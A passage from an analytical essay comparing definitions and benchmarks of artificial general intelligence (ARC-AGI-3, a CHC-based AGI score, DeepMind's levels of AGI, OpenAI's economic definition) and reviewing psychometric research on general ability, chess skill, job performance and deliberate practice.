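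But the number of actions captures only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures the experience a system gains during a game and leaves out what the system knew beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a large language model is trained on far more text than any person has read. Defenders of the test can reply that his formula counts only relevant knowledge, so if the games are new, a model's knowledge of chemistry or French gives it no advantage. The answer depends on how much of Astra's training was relevant to small, wordless grid games, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure.

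The suspicion that developers prepared their systems for the test comes mainly from what happened to the earlier tests. ARC Prize showed a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, and developers have had the public games since March 2026. They could have generated thousands of similar games and trained on them. The hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones, so such training would help less than it did with the grid puzzles. According to ARC Prize, one prize winner in the current competition said that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. Still, every hidden game has the same kind of screen, the same few controls and the same progression from easy to hard levels. A system that has practised on many such games will have learned to try every key, look for something that resembles a goal, and treat each level as building on the one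 before. The human testers may have picked up the same habits from ordinary video games.

ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no sign of such practice comparable to the colour names that revealed it in Gemini. This is only weak evidence that Astra had none, because practice could teach a model to explore a game in a sensible order, and that habit would leave no such sign.

A system could do well without practice and still be good at only one kind of task. Chollet's argument implies that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. The ARC tests are supposed to be that exception, because every puzzle or game requires the player to learn something new. Critics can object that learning grid games is itself a skill, so a high score measures skill at ARC. ARC Prize concedes much of this, describing the test as tightly bounded,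 with fixed goals and rules that always have the same effect. Someone learning a new job, by contrast, faces vague aims, colleagues who disagree about them, and results that may take months to arrive.

In 2019 Chollet recommended validating a test of general intelligence by showing statistically that success on it correlates with success on a range of real tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper offers weaker evidence. It argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models when other benchmarks didn't, and that these models then proved useful for programming and other work. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and reasoning models could have improved at puzzles and at programming for separate reasons.

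Releasing a new test whenever systems master the old one does not fully answer the objection either. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence. A low ARC score is better evidence against AGI than a high score is for it. If people can easily learn something that a system cannot, the gap exists. When the system passes, the gap might have closed, or the designers might not yet have found the tasks that would reveal it.

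### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Two experiments would distinguish the three explanations fairly well. In the first, a developer would train two models that differ only in whether their training includes games like those in ARC-AGI-3, then test both on the hidden games. In the second, examiners would give a system and people the same unannounced learning tasks of several kinds, such as an invented language, the controls of a mock laboratory instrument, or a card game with a partner. They would compare how much experience the system and the people needed.

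| Explanation | Hidden games, after training without similar games | Unannounced kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Astra learns more efficiently in general | still high | high |
| Developers prepared it for such games | much lower | low |
| It learns efficiently, but only in such games | still high | low |

The closest thing so far to the second experiment was the release of ARC-AGI-3, since developers had less time to prepare for it than for the grid puzzles. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scores of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Such a large drop would be expected if much of the ARC-AGI-2 score came from preparation, but OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness accounts for some of the drop, and the scoring accounts for more. A system that finished every game with 3.6 times as many actions as people would also score about 7.8%. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence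 that preparation explains the ARC-AGI-2 score than the raw numbers suggest, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI prepared Astra for the games.

Astra's results still suggest some real gain in learning, because the games were hidden, their mechanics differed from the public ones, and the adapter contained no strategies. Preparation may have contributed, but only by giving Astra broadly useful habits of exploration, which are themselves a modest kind of general ability. The unannounced tasks would test whether those habits help with anything other than games.

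Cost per task can help too, provided that examiners compare it across kinds of task. Running Astra on the 55 hidden games cost $26,098 with the standard harness at the maximum setting, or about $475 per game. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. By price, Astra was roughly 20 to 40 times less efficient than people, although it needed fewer actions. The prices aren't strictly comparable, since most of a tester's pay is for time and willingness to turn up. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

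These costs will probably fall, as they did by a factor of about 400 on ARC-AGI-1. A fall on the same games would be weak evidence of better learning, because cheaper computing and practice on similar games would also lower costs. A better test would be to measure the initial cost of reaching human-level skill on each new kind of task as examiners introduce it. After adjusting for the price of computing, that cost should fall from one new kind to the next if systems are becoming more efficient learners, and stay about the same if developers have merely prepared for one kind after another.

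## The view that general intelligence is breadth of performance

On this view, a system is generally intelligent if it does enough different things well enough, regardless of how it came to do them. Chollet does not count a system as intelligent if its developers wrote every solution into it. A defender of breadth would call the same system generally intelligent, provided that the solutions covered a wide enough range of tasks. Both would deny that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, Chollet because its programmers supplied the skill and the defender of breadth because it could only play chess.

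Anyone who takes this view needs a list of things to do and a standard of performance for each. Some researchers base the list on psychologists' classification of human abilities, and others base it on tasks or jobs. A few use no fixed list and ask whether AI systems already do what we expect of an individual person.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It lists ten broad abilities, adapted from CHC theory, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop that theory, co-wrote the paper. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. The list leaves out physical skills because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not the body that carries out its decisions.

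Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones, and most points depend on reaching a pass mark. For both points in science, a system needs the top grade in two of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology. Induction is worth four points, two for Raven's matrices described in words and two for the same kind of puzzle shown as images. In each format, a system gets two points for matching the top 10% of people, one for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and none for scoring below the 50th. To test long-term memory, an examiner might give the system a 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the plot in a new session without internet access.

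Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a dataset, so examiners can use the best tests available at the time. They also want examiners to reword questions to check that a system hasn't memorised the answers. They accept the drawback that two examiners may arrive at different scores.

The pass marks also make the scores coarse. Visual perception covers five tasks, including captioning pictures and noticing when a video shows something physically impossible. A system proficient at one of them gets two points out of four, and no more until it is proficient at all five.

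### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

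The paper also gives GPT-5's total as 58%, because its summary table has 5 points for working memory where the detailed table has 4.

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score. Of the 30 extra points, 12 come from vision, hearing and the kinds of working memory that depend on them, where GPT-4 could not score because it handled only text. Another 13 come from reasoning and mathematics.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose first author also co-wrote the definition, examines where GPT-5 lost points. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a set of spatial puzzles, where an OpenAI model from the year before scored 43.8% and people averaged 88.9%. On a test of very specific facts, it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions, while the definition requires a rate below 5%.

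Poor reasoning may explain few of the points that GPT-5 lost in reasoning. Leading models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices when they saw the images. When they read descriptions of the same puzzles instead, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. An engineer found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic considerably lowered models' scores. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models have more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them.

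In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although much stronger models had since come out. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Long-term memory storage is worth 10 points, so no model can pass 95% without earning more than half of them. Khoja and Hiscott think that this will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but that ordinary engineering should close the other gaps.

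People have argued publicly about AGI without agreeing on any such score. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another of the definition's authors, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus on this point. But it criticises him for then turning to ten requirements from a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence, when he had already helped write a definition.

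### Capability contortions

A model with a very large working memory can seem to have long-term memory. Its context window is the amount of material it can take into account at once. If a user pastes last week's conversations into the window, the model can answer questions about them, but in the next session it can't unless someone supplies them again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to make up for a weakness. Answers that rely on pasted conversations earn no points for long-term memory, because examiners must test that in a new session.

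Suppose a model can take in 750,000 words at once and works as an assistant in an office that produces 50,000 words of emails, documents and meeting notes a day. It will seem to remember everything for 15 working days. After that its context window is full, and someone has to delete or summarise part of the record. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts are expensive and can overload a model's attention. They count internet search as another contortion because it can hide how often a model recalls facts incorrectly and doesn't give the model a memory of its past interactions with a user.

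This worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that only performance matters. A forgetful manager who runs her department well with the help of a notebook gives her employer no reason to complain. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they treat performance as evidence of them. A stricter defender of breadth would count whatever the system achieves with its notebook, and would mark it down only for tasks that go wrong when the notebook is full. The two sides would also disagree about which of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores to count. The stricter defender would accept the higher score, from the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning, as a measure of what the system can do.

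### A human map for machines

CHC theory groups tasks together because they correlate in people, but those tasks need not belong together in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for part of this problem. They doubt that tests of fluid reasoning, which strongly predict people's performance on other tests, do the same for AI systems, so they give reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability.

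Their ten categories, however, come from the same human correlations they decline to use for the weights. Raven's matrices illustrate how a single human category can cover abilities that are separate in a model. CHC theory treats induction as one narrow ability, but a model can be better than most people at induction in words and worse than most at induction with pictures. A classification of AI abilities might need to separate text from images before it separates reasoning from memory.

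CHC theory's list of human abilities may also have gaps. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it easily misses anything that nearly all adults do equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues include some questions about such things, like what happens if you drop a glass bottle on a concrete floor. But CHC theory gives little guidance about which other easy things a machine might fail to do.

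### Breadth over tasks

Measuring breadth with a list of tasks requires no assumption about how abilities divide up. Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates systems on two scales. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes these as how many tasks a system can do and how well it does each one. Deep Blue, a chess computer, was narrow but strong, while Todd suggests the early language model GPT-2 as an example of a general but weak system.

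Morris and colleagues defined their levels of performance by comparison with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than all people |

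The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" applies its performance levels separately to narrow and general systems. To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

A system's level depends on how many tasks it has to pass. Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile on seven of ten tasks and at the 10th on the other three, while system B is at the 55th on all ten. If a level requires passing seven tasks, A is an expert and B is competent. If it requires passing nine, B is still competent but A is not.

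The levels also lacked a set of tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Morris and Legg, still found no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI. They propose ten cognitive faculties, based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and a procedure for testing systems against them. Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) announced the framework and a public competition to build the tests. Google DeepMind's researchers have moved from an open list of tasks towards a classification of human abilities, and they now face the same question as Hendrycks and colleagues about whether such a classification fits machines.

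### Breadth over paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The press often shortens this definition. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), an article about the launch of GPT-5, describes OpenAI's AGI as a highly autonomous system that can do a human's job. That is a far easier standard, since one job is a tiny part of an economy's work. Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that GPT-5 lacked many important things, including the ability to keep learning after its release. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is consistent with this.

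In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert, without knowing which is which. Each task comes with instructions and ends with a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The test is better evidence of whether the work is valuable than of whether the system is autonomous, because a job also involves finding out what needs doing and dealing with the consequences.

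A standard based on economic value can also shift while a system stays the same. Suppose an economy spends £60 on clerical work for every £40 on care, and a new system does all the clerical work better than people. It then outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so it counts as AGI. If competition then cuts the price of the clerical work from £60 to £6, that work makes up only 13% of spending, and the system no longer counts as AGI because its success made the work cheaper. A defender of the standard could fix the list of jobs at a certain date, but would then have to explain why that year's economy defines general intelligence.

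Profit is an even worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also be worth billions.

### A standard that no person meets

Many definitions require AGI to do anything that any human can do, but no single person can do all of that. Such a system would have to match Einstein at physics and Carlsen at chess, though "anything a human can do" sounds like a description of an ordinary person. If "skilled adults" means people who have learned the task in question, no individual reaches even the "competent" level, and every person is at most an "emerging" general intelligence. Research on expertise suggests, for example, that a good accountant is unlikely to translate Hungarian as well as the median professional translator or write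 software as well as the median programmer.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by choosing abilities that well-educated people frequently have, rather than the combined skills of all such people. But even if each of the ten abilities is common, few people may have all of them. A perfect score requires competition-level algebra, undergraduate probability and a result in the top 10% on Raven's matrices. They accept that a perfect score describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree.

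How many people could meet such a standard depends on how closely human abilities correlate. Suppose a person has to be in the top 10% on each of ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in ten billion would qualify, which probably means nobody alive. If they are normally distributed and each pair correlates at 0.6, roughly as the broad abilities do in people, about one person in 250 would qualify. At the same correlation, about one person in eight would be above average on all ten.

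These correlations also mean that a person who passes nine of the tests has a good chance of passing the tenth. An examiner can't assume this about a machine. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage.

There is still reason to require AGI to do more than one person can. A company needs accountants, translators and programmers, and it can run many copies of one system, so it may well want to know whether that system could replace them all. What people feared or hoped for from AGI, such as rapid scientific progress, is also mostly the work of exceptional specialists. But a system that couldn't replace the whole staff could still be more versatile than any one employee.

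### The claim that AGI already exists

If AGI only has to match what we expect of one person, it may already exist. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made this claim about an earlier generation of language models. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's computers are far faster.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks made a new case for the claim in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument at length, and philosophers and other readers dispute it in the comments.

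Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They treat people as clearly having general intelligence and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it, and they accept that any exact line in between would be arbitrary. We judge whether other people understand by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge AI systems in the same way.

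Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because few people reach it either, and they point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

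We can rely on weaker evidence of general intelligence in people because their abilities correlate and nearly all of them share certain basic abilities. We assume, for example, that a mathematics olympiad medallist can remember yesterday's conversation. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models of 2025 had reached gold-medal standard in the olympiad but could not carry new knowledge from one session to the next. To treat people and machines equally, we may have to test machines on abilities we take for granted in people.

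The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a broader version of this objection in the Daily Nous discussion. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we already know that a human brain produced it, so the person is probably doing something like what we do. Similarly, if we knew that many people were making convincing imitation fruit, we would rightly be more careful about judging fruit by its appearance. Maudlin also argues that a huge look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent.

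The table shows that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is less help in judging real systems. A table covering every message of 1,000 characters, with 30 possible symbols in each position, would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ stored replies, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system small enough to build has to use the same parts to answer many different questions, which makes it less like a table. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being so large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

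Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that language models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good a player as one who took one year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge.

Another objection is that models make things up. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and state them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies that models make completely different kinds of mistake, and another commenter adds that a professor can usually say which things she knows less well. These are fair criticisms of the models of the time, but the difference between models and people may be temporary. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models made up answers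 far less often than OpenAI's and were approaching human rates.

The definition causes problems when Chen and colleagues discuss bodies and goals. They say that general intelligence doesn't require a body, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered our questions by radio. Daniel Story objects that they began by defining general intelligence through the cognitive tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling movement. If they can drop those tasks as too specific to humans, critics can ask why they keep the rest. Chen and colleagues similarly compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when consulted. Will Conner replies that an oracle may be intelligent without being generally intelligent, since general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly.

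Kenny Easwaran questions Chen and colleagues' assumption that people have general intelligence, and doubts that Turing would have made it. They set aside the view, defended by Goldfeder and colleagues, that nobody has general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. The difference matters because a system could be as general as a person and still fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

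David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He thinks someone with such a condition can still be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the comparison with amnesia, but to warn that a system with an overall score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be severely limited. The two positions are compatible, because a person with amnesia can reason well about almost any problem she is given and still be unable to do a job that depends on remembering last week.

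## How well general ability predicts skill in people

Psychologists have compared people's scores on ability tests with their chess skill and job performance. They have also compared skill with hours of practice. If skill comes almost entirely from practice, ability tests should predict very little of it, at least among experts.

### Chess

Chess is a convenient test case because it is purely intellectual and has an objective measure of skill. A player's Elo rating rises and falls with their tournament results, and experts typically have ratings above 2,000 and beginners below 800. In 2007 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues claimed that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in chess, music, sport or medicine.

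In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a meta-analysis, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants in total. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid ability, 0.22 with crystallised ability, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected an error in how they had adjusted for studies that took several measurements from the same people. The average correlation then fell from 0.24 to 0.22, and the correlations with crystallised ability and processing speed were no longer statistically significant.

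The correlation with chess skill depended on the type of test. It was 0.35 for numerical tests, 0.19 for verbal tests and only 0.13 for visuospatial tests, although chess looks like a spatial game. The average for full IQ tests was 0.10, but it came from six correlations, one of which was −0.51 in a small group of elite young players. Without that group, the average is 0.24.

Fluid ability predicted skill much better among younger and weaker players:

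| Players | Correlation of fluid ability with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Average age under 18 | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Unranked | 0.32 |
| Ranked | 0.14 |
| Average rating below 2,000 | 0.10 |
| Average rating 2,000 or more | −0.10 |

These figures come from the 2016 analysis. They fit Ericsson's view that experts acquire methods that gradually free them from the limits of their general ability. But all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, so nobody can tell whether age or skill made the difference. Researchers also measured skill differently in the two groups, using ratings for ranked players and nearly always a chess test for unranked ones. Having to choose the best move on a printed board is rather like answering an intelligence test question, which could raise the correlation for unranked players.

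Ranked players' ratings also varied less than those in the rating system as a whole, with an average standard deviation of 148 points rather than 200. If the true correlation were 0.32, this narrower range alone would lower it to about 0.24. The observed correlation was well below that, at 0.14, but with so few studies the true figure for ranked players could be as high as 0.25.

In the five studies that reported IQ, the players averaged 120.5, and their scores varied about as much as those of the general population. So in these samples, learning that someone plays chess raises the estimate of their IQ by about 20 points. At a correlation of 0.22, learning that they are two standard deviations better than the average player, or in about the top 2%, adds only another 7. A 2011 review cited by Burgoyne and colleagues concluded that people of higher ability are more attracted to chess, which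 would explain much of the 20 points.

### Job performance

The best-known estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance is 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They took it from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which drew on hundreds of studies in which the US Employment Service compared test scores with supervisors' ratings. In jobs of medium complexity, the raw correlation between scores and ratings was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

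The first correction allows for unreliable ratings. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers would correlate at 0.60, so a single rating is an imprecise measure of performance. Dividing 0.28 by √0.60 gives 0.36, the estimated correlation with performance itself.

The second correction, for range restriction, increased the estimate by a further 42%. Suppose test scores and performance correlate at 0.5 among all applicants for a job. If both have a variance of 1, the test accounts for 0.25 of the variance in performance and everything else for 0.75. The firm hires the half of the applicants with the highest test scores. The variance of test scores among them is only 0.36, so the test now contributes 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09, and everything else still contributes 0.75. The test's share of the variance has fallen to 0.09/0.84, or 11%, and the correlation among employees is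 the square root of that, 0.33.

To reverse the calculation, let r be the correlation among employees and U the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. Here U is 1/0.60, or 1.67. Then

corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)) = 0.55 / 1.09 = 0.50.

This correction works because the firm hired people for their test scores. Suppose it had instead hired the half of applicants with the best interview ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores. The standard deviation of the employees' test scores would then be 0.92 and U would be 1.09, so the same formula would raise an observed correlation of 0.33 only to 0.36. A researcher who wrongly used a U of 1.67 would still get 0.50.

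In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that psychologists, including themselves, had been making this kind of mistake for decades. In about 80% of the studies Hunter used, researchers tested people who already had the job. In the rest, they tested applicants but did not show employers the scores. Employers could not have used the scores to decide whom to hire, so the scores should have varied nearly as much among employees as among applicants.

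Hunter nevertheless used a U of 1.5. He had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and treated their spread of scores as the spread among applicants for each one. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a U of 1.5 would require firms to have already selected severely by some method that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test. They thought this implausible, and 264 later studies with the same test gave a U of just 1.06. They therefore made no correction for range restriction, and they included jobs of every complexity:

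| Studies | Observed correlation | After correction for unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General Aptitude Test Battery, earlier studies | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| General Aptitude Test Battery, later studies | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| European Community | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The average for ability tests, weighted by sample size, is 0.31, down from 0.51 in the 1998 summary. Leaving out the range correction accounts for 0.15 of the drop, and the choice of jobs and studies accounts for the remaining 0.05. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, ranked first in the revised list of hiring methods. They had tied with ability tests in the 1998 summary.

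Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the reasoning for leaving out the correction. Other critics objected that mixing simple and complex jobs lowers the estimate. If earlier hiring narrowed the range at all, a correction of zero is too small, but it can't be far too small unless employers had been hiring by something very like the test. In the most extreme case that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible on average, firms hired the best 5% of applicants by a method that correlated at 0.5 with the test. Correcting for that would raise the estimate only from 0.31 to about 0.35, so the critics have a fair point in principle, but it could not restore the estimate to 0.51.

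The correlation is lower in newer data. The observed correlation for the American test fell from 0.25 in earlier studies to 0.21 in later ones. In 2024, Paul Sackett and another group of colleagues combined studies from this century and estimated a correlation of about 0.22 after corrections. Jobs may have changed, or supervisors may now value qualities that the tests don't measure.

### Practice

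In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer proposed that differences in skill come largely from deliberate practice (roughly, activities designed to improve performance). They asked violin students at a Berlin academy how much they had practised alone since taking up the instrument. By age 20, the best students had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

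Expertise requires long practice, but differences in practice may not explain differences in skill. In one study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to become masters.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 correlations from 88 studies and 11,135 people. *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) revised the results, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the new figures.

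| Field | Number of correlations | Variance in skill explained by practice, 2014 | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sport | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | under 1% | 1% |

Overall, practice explained 14% of the variance. The other 86% includes not only talent but also measurement error, the quality of teaching and the age at which people start. In one study of chess players, 24% of those who started by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. The 14% may overstate the effect of practice. As the psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out, people tend to give up things they do badly, so those with more ability may practise more.

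In games, practice predicts skill much better than ability does. Practice explains 24% of the variance, while ability explains about 5% in chess. At work, ability is the better predictor. Ability tests have a correlation of 0.31 with job performance, so they explain nearly 10% of the variance, or 4 to 8% before any correction, while practice explains about 1%. The 1% figure is shaky because it comes from only 321 people and because hours of practice are hard to separate from hours of ordinary work in most professions.

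Estimates of how much practice matters depended heavily on how researchers measured practice. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 20% of the variance when interviewers asked people to recall it, 12% when people filled in a questionnaire, and only 5% when someone had kept a log. Skilled people may overestimate how much they practised years ago. But a log leaves out any practice before it began, so the 5% could be too low.

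### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson objected that Macnamara and her colleagues had counted too many activities as deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) say the original definition required individual training under a qualified teacher. The teacher sets a goal the student can picture, such as the sound of a passage, and an exercise that gives immediate feedback. The student then tries repeatedly to get closer to the goal. Ericsson and Harwell call serious work alone without such a teacher "purposeful practice", and simply playing games or doing a job "naive practice". They say the meta-analysis mixed all three kinds of practice with competitions and general experience.

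Ericsson and Kyle Harwell kept only 14 of the 88 studies. In those 14, practice correlated with performance at 0.54, which explains 29% of the variance. After they corrected for unreliable measurement, the correlation rose to 0.78 and the variance explained rose to 61%, enough to support the claim that practice explains most of the differences in skill.

Hambrick and colleagues replied that the 61% depends on a low estimate of how reliably people recall their practice. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.60, but Ericsson had previously reported 0.7 to 0.8. If the reliability is 0.80 for both practice and performance, the share falls to 46%. Hambrick and colleagues also pointed out that in 2014 Ericsson had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some of his own that he had used to argue for deliberate practice. Seven of the eight correlations that he and Harwell counted as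 deliberate practice in 2019 came from studies he had rejected in 2014. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson denied changing the definition.

If a teacher's guidance is what makes practice effective, deliberate practice should predict skill better than purposeful practice does. In Ericsson and Harwell's own analysis, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.51, too close to show a difference. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the Berlin violin study with 39 students in Cleveland and tested for the same difference. The interviewers did not know how good each student was, which removed a possible source of bias in the original study. Practice still had a substantial effect, but it was considerably smaller than in Berlin, and the amount of practice in the three groups did not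 follow their order of skill. Practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the variance in skill than practice alone.

In a similar argument about sport, Ericsson (2016) complained that a later meta-analysis of athletes left out two estimates in which individual training with a coach correlated with performance at 0.87 and 0.92. At least the first of these comes from comparing groups of athletes, which tends to give high correlations. In the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 26% of the variance when researchers compared groups such as amateurs and professionals, and 8% when they used standardised scores. The reply, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), accused Ericsson of contradictions and omissions, and stood by the estimate that practice explains 18% of the variance in sport. Among elite athletes the figure was 1%. Range restriction must account for some of that drop,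 since elite athletes differ less from one another, but Ericsson and his colleagues had said in 1993 that practice was closely related to differences even among the elite.

Ericsson was right that hours are a crude measure of practice, because an hour of mindless repetition counts as much as an hour spent carefully correcting mistakes. Better measures might well explain more of the variance in skill. For now, the claim that practice largely accounts for differences in skill relies on a few studies and a generous correction, and it is much less secure than the claim that experts need a great deal of practice.

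### When a task becomes routine

General ability might matter at first and then stop mattering once someone has learned the skill. In 1988 the American psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed a theory of when this happens. Beginners have to understand the instructions and work out what to do, so general ability strongly affects their performance. With practice, they no longer have to think through each step, and differences in their performance depend more on perceptual speed, the ability to notice and compare simple things quickly. Once the task is automatic, the speed and accuracy of their movements matter most.

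Ackerman expected this sequence only for tasks with consistent demands. A typist always presses the same key for the same letter, so she can eventually stop thinking about it. A lawyer meets new facts in every case, so the whole job can never become automatic. In work like this, general ability should keep predicting performance however experienced people are. Its predictive power should also fade more slowly in complex tasks, because learners need longer to work out what to do.

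Research on job performance supports this exception. Burgoyne and colleagues cite studies in which general ability predicted performance as well among experienced workers as among new ones. If most jobs were like typing, the correlation should have shrunk with experience. The chess results look more like Ackerman's main sequence, since strong players can recognise many positions they have met before. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that chess players may be able to get around the limits of their general ability, but that musicians can't when they sight-read, because they have to play unfamiliar music at once.

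The meta-analysis of practice also offers indirect support. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Practice should matter most where people can make their performance routine. But these studies did not measure general ability, so they can't show that it explains what practice does not in the unpredictable tasks.

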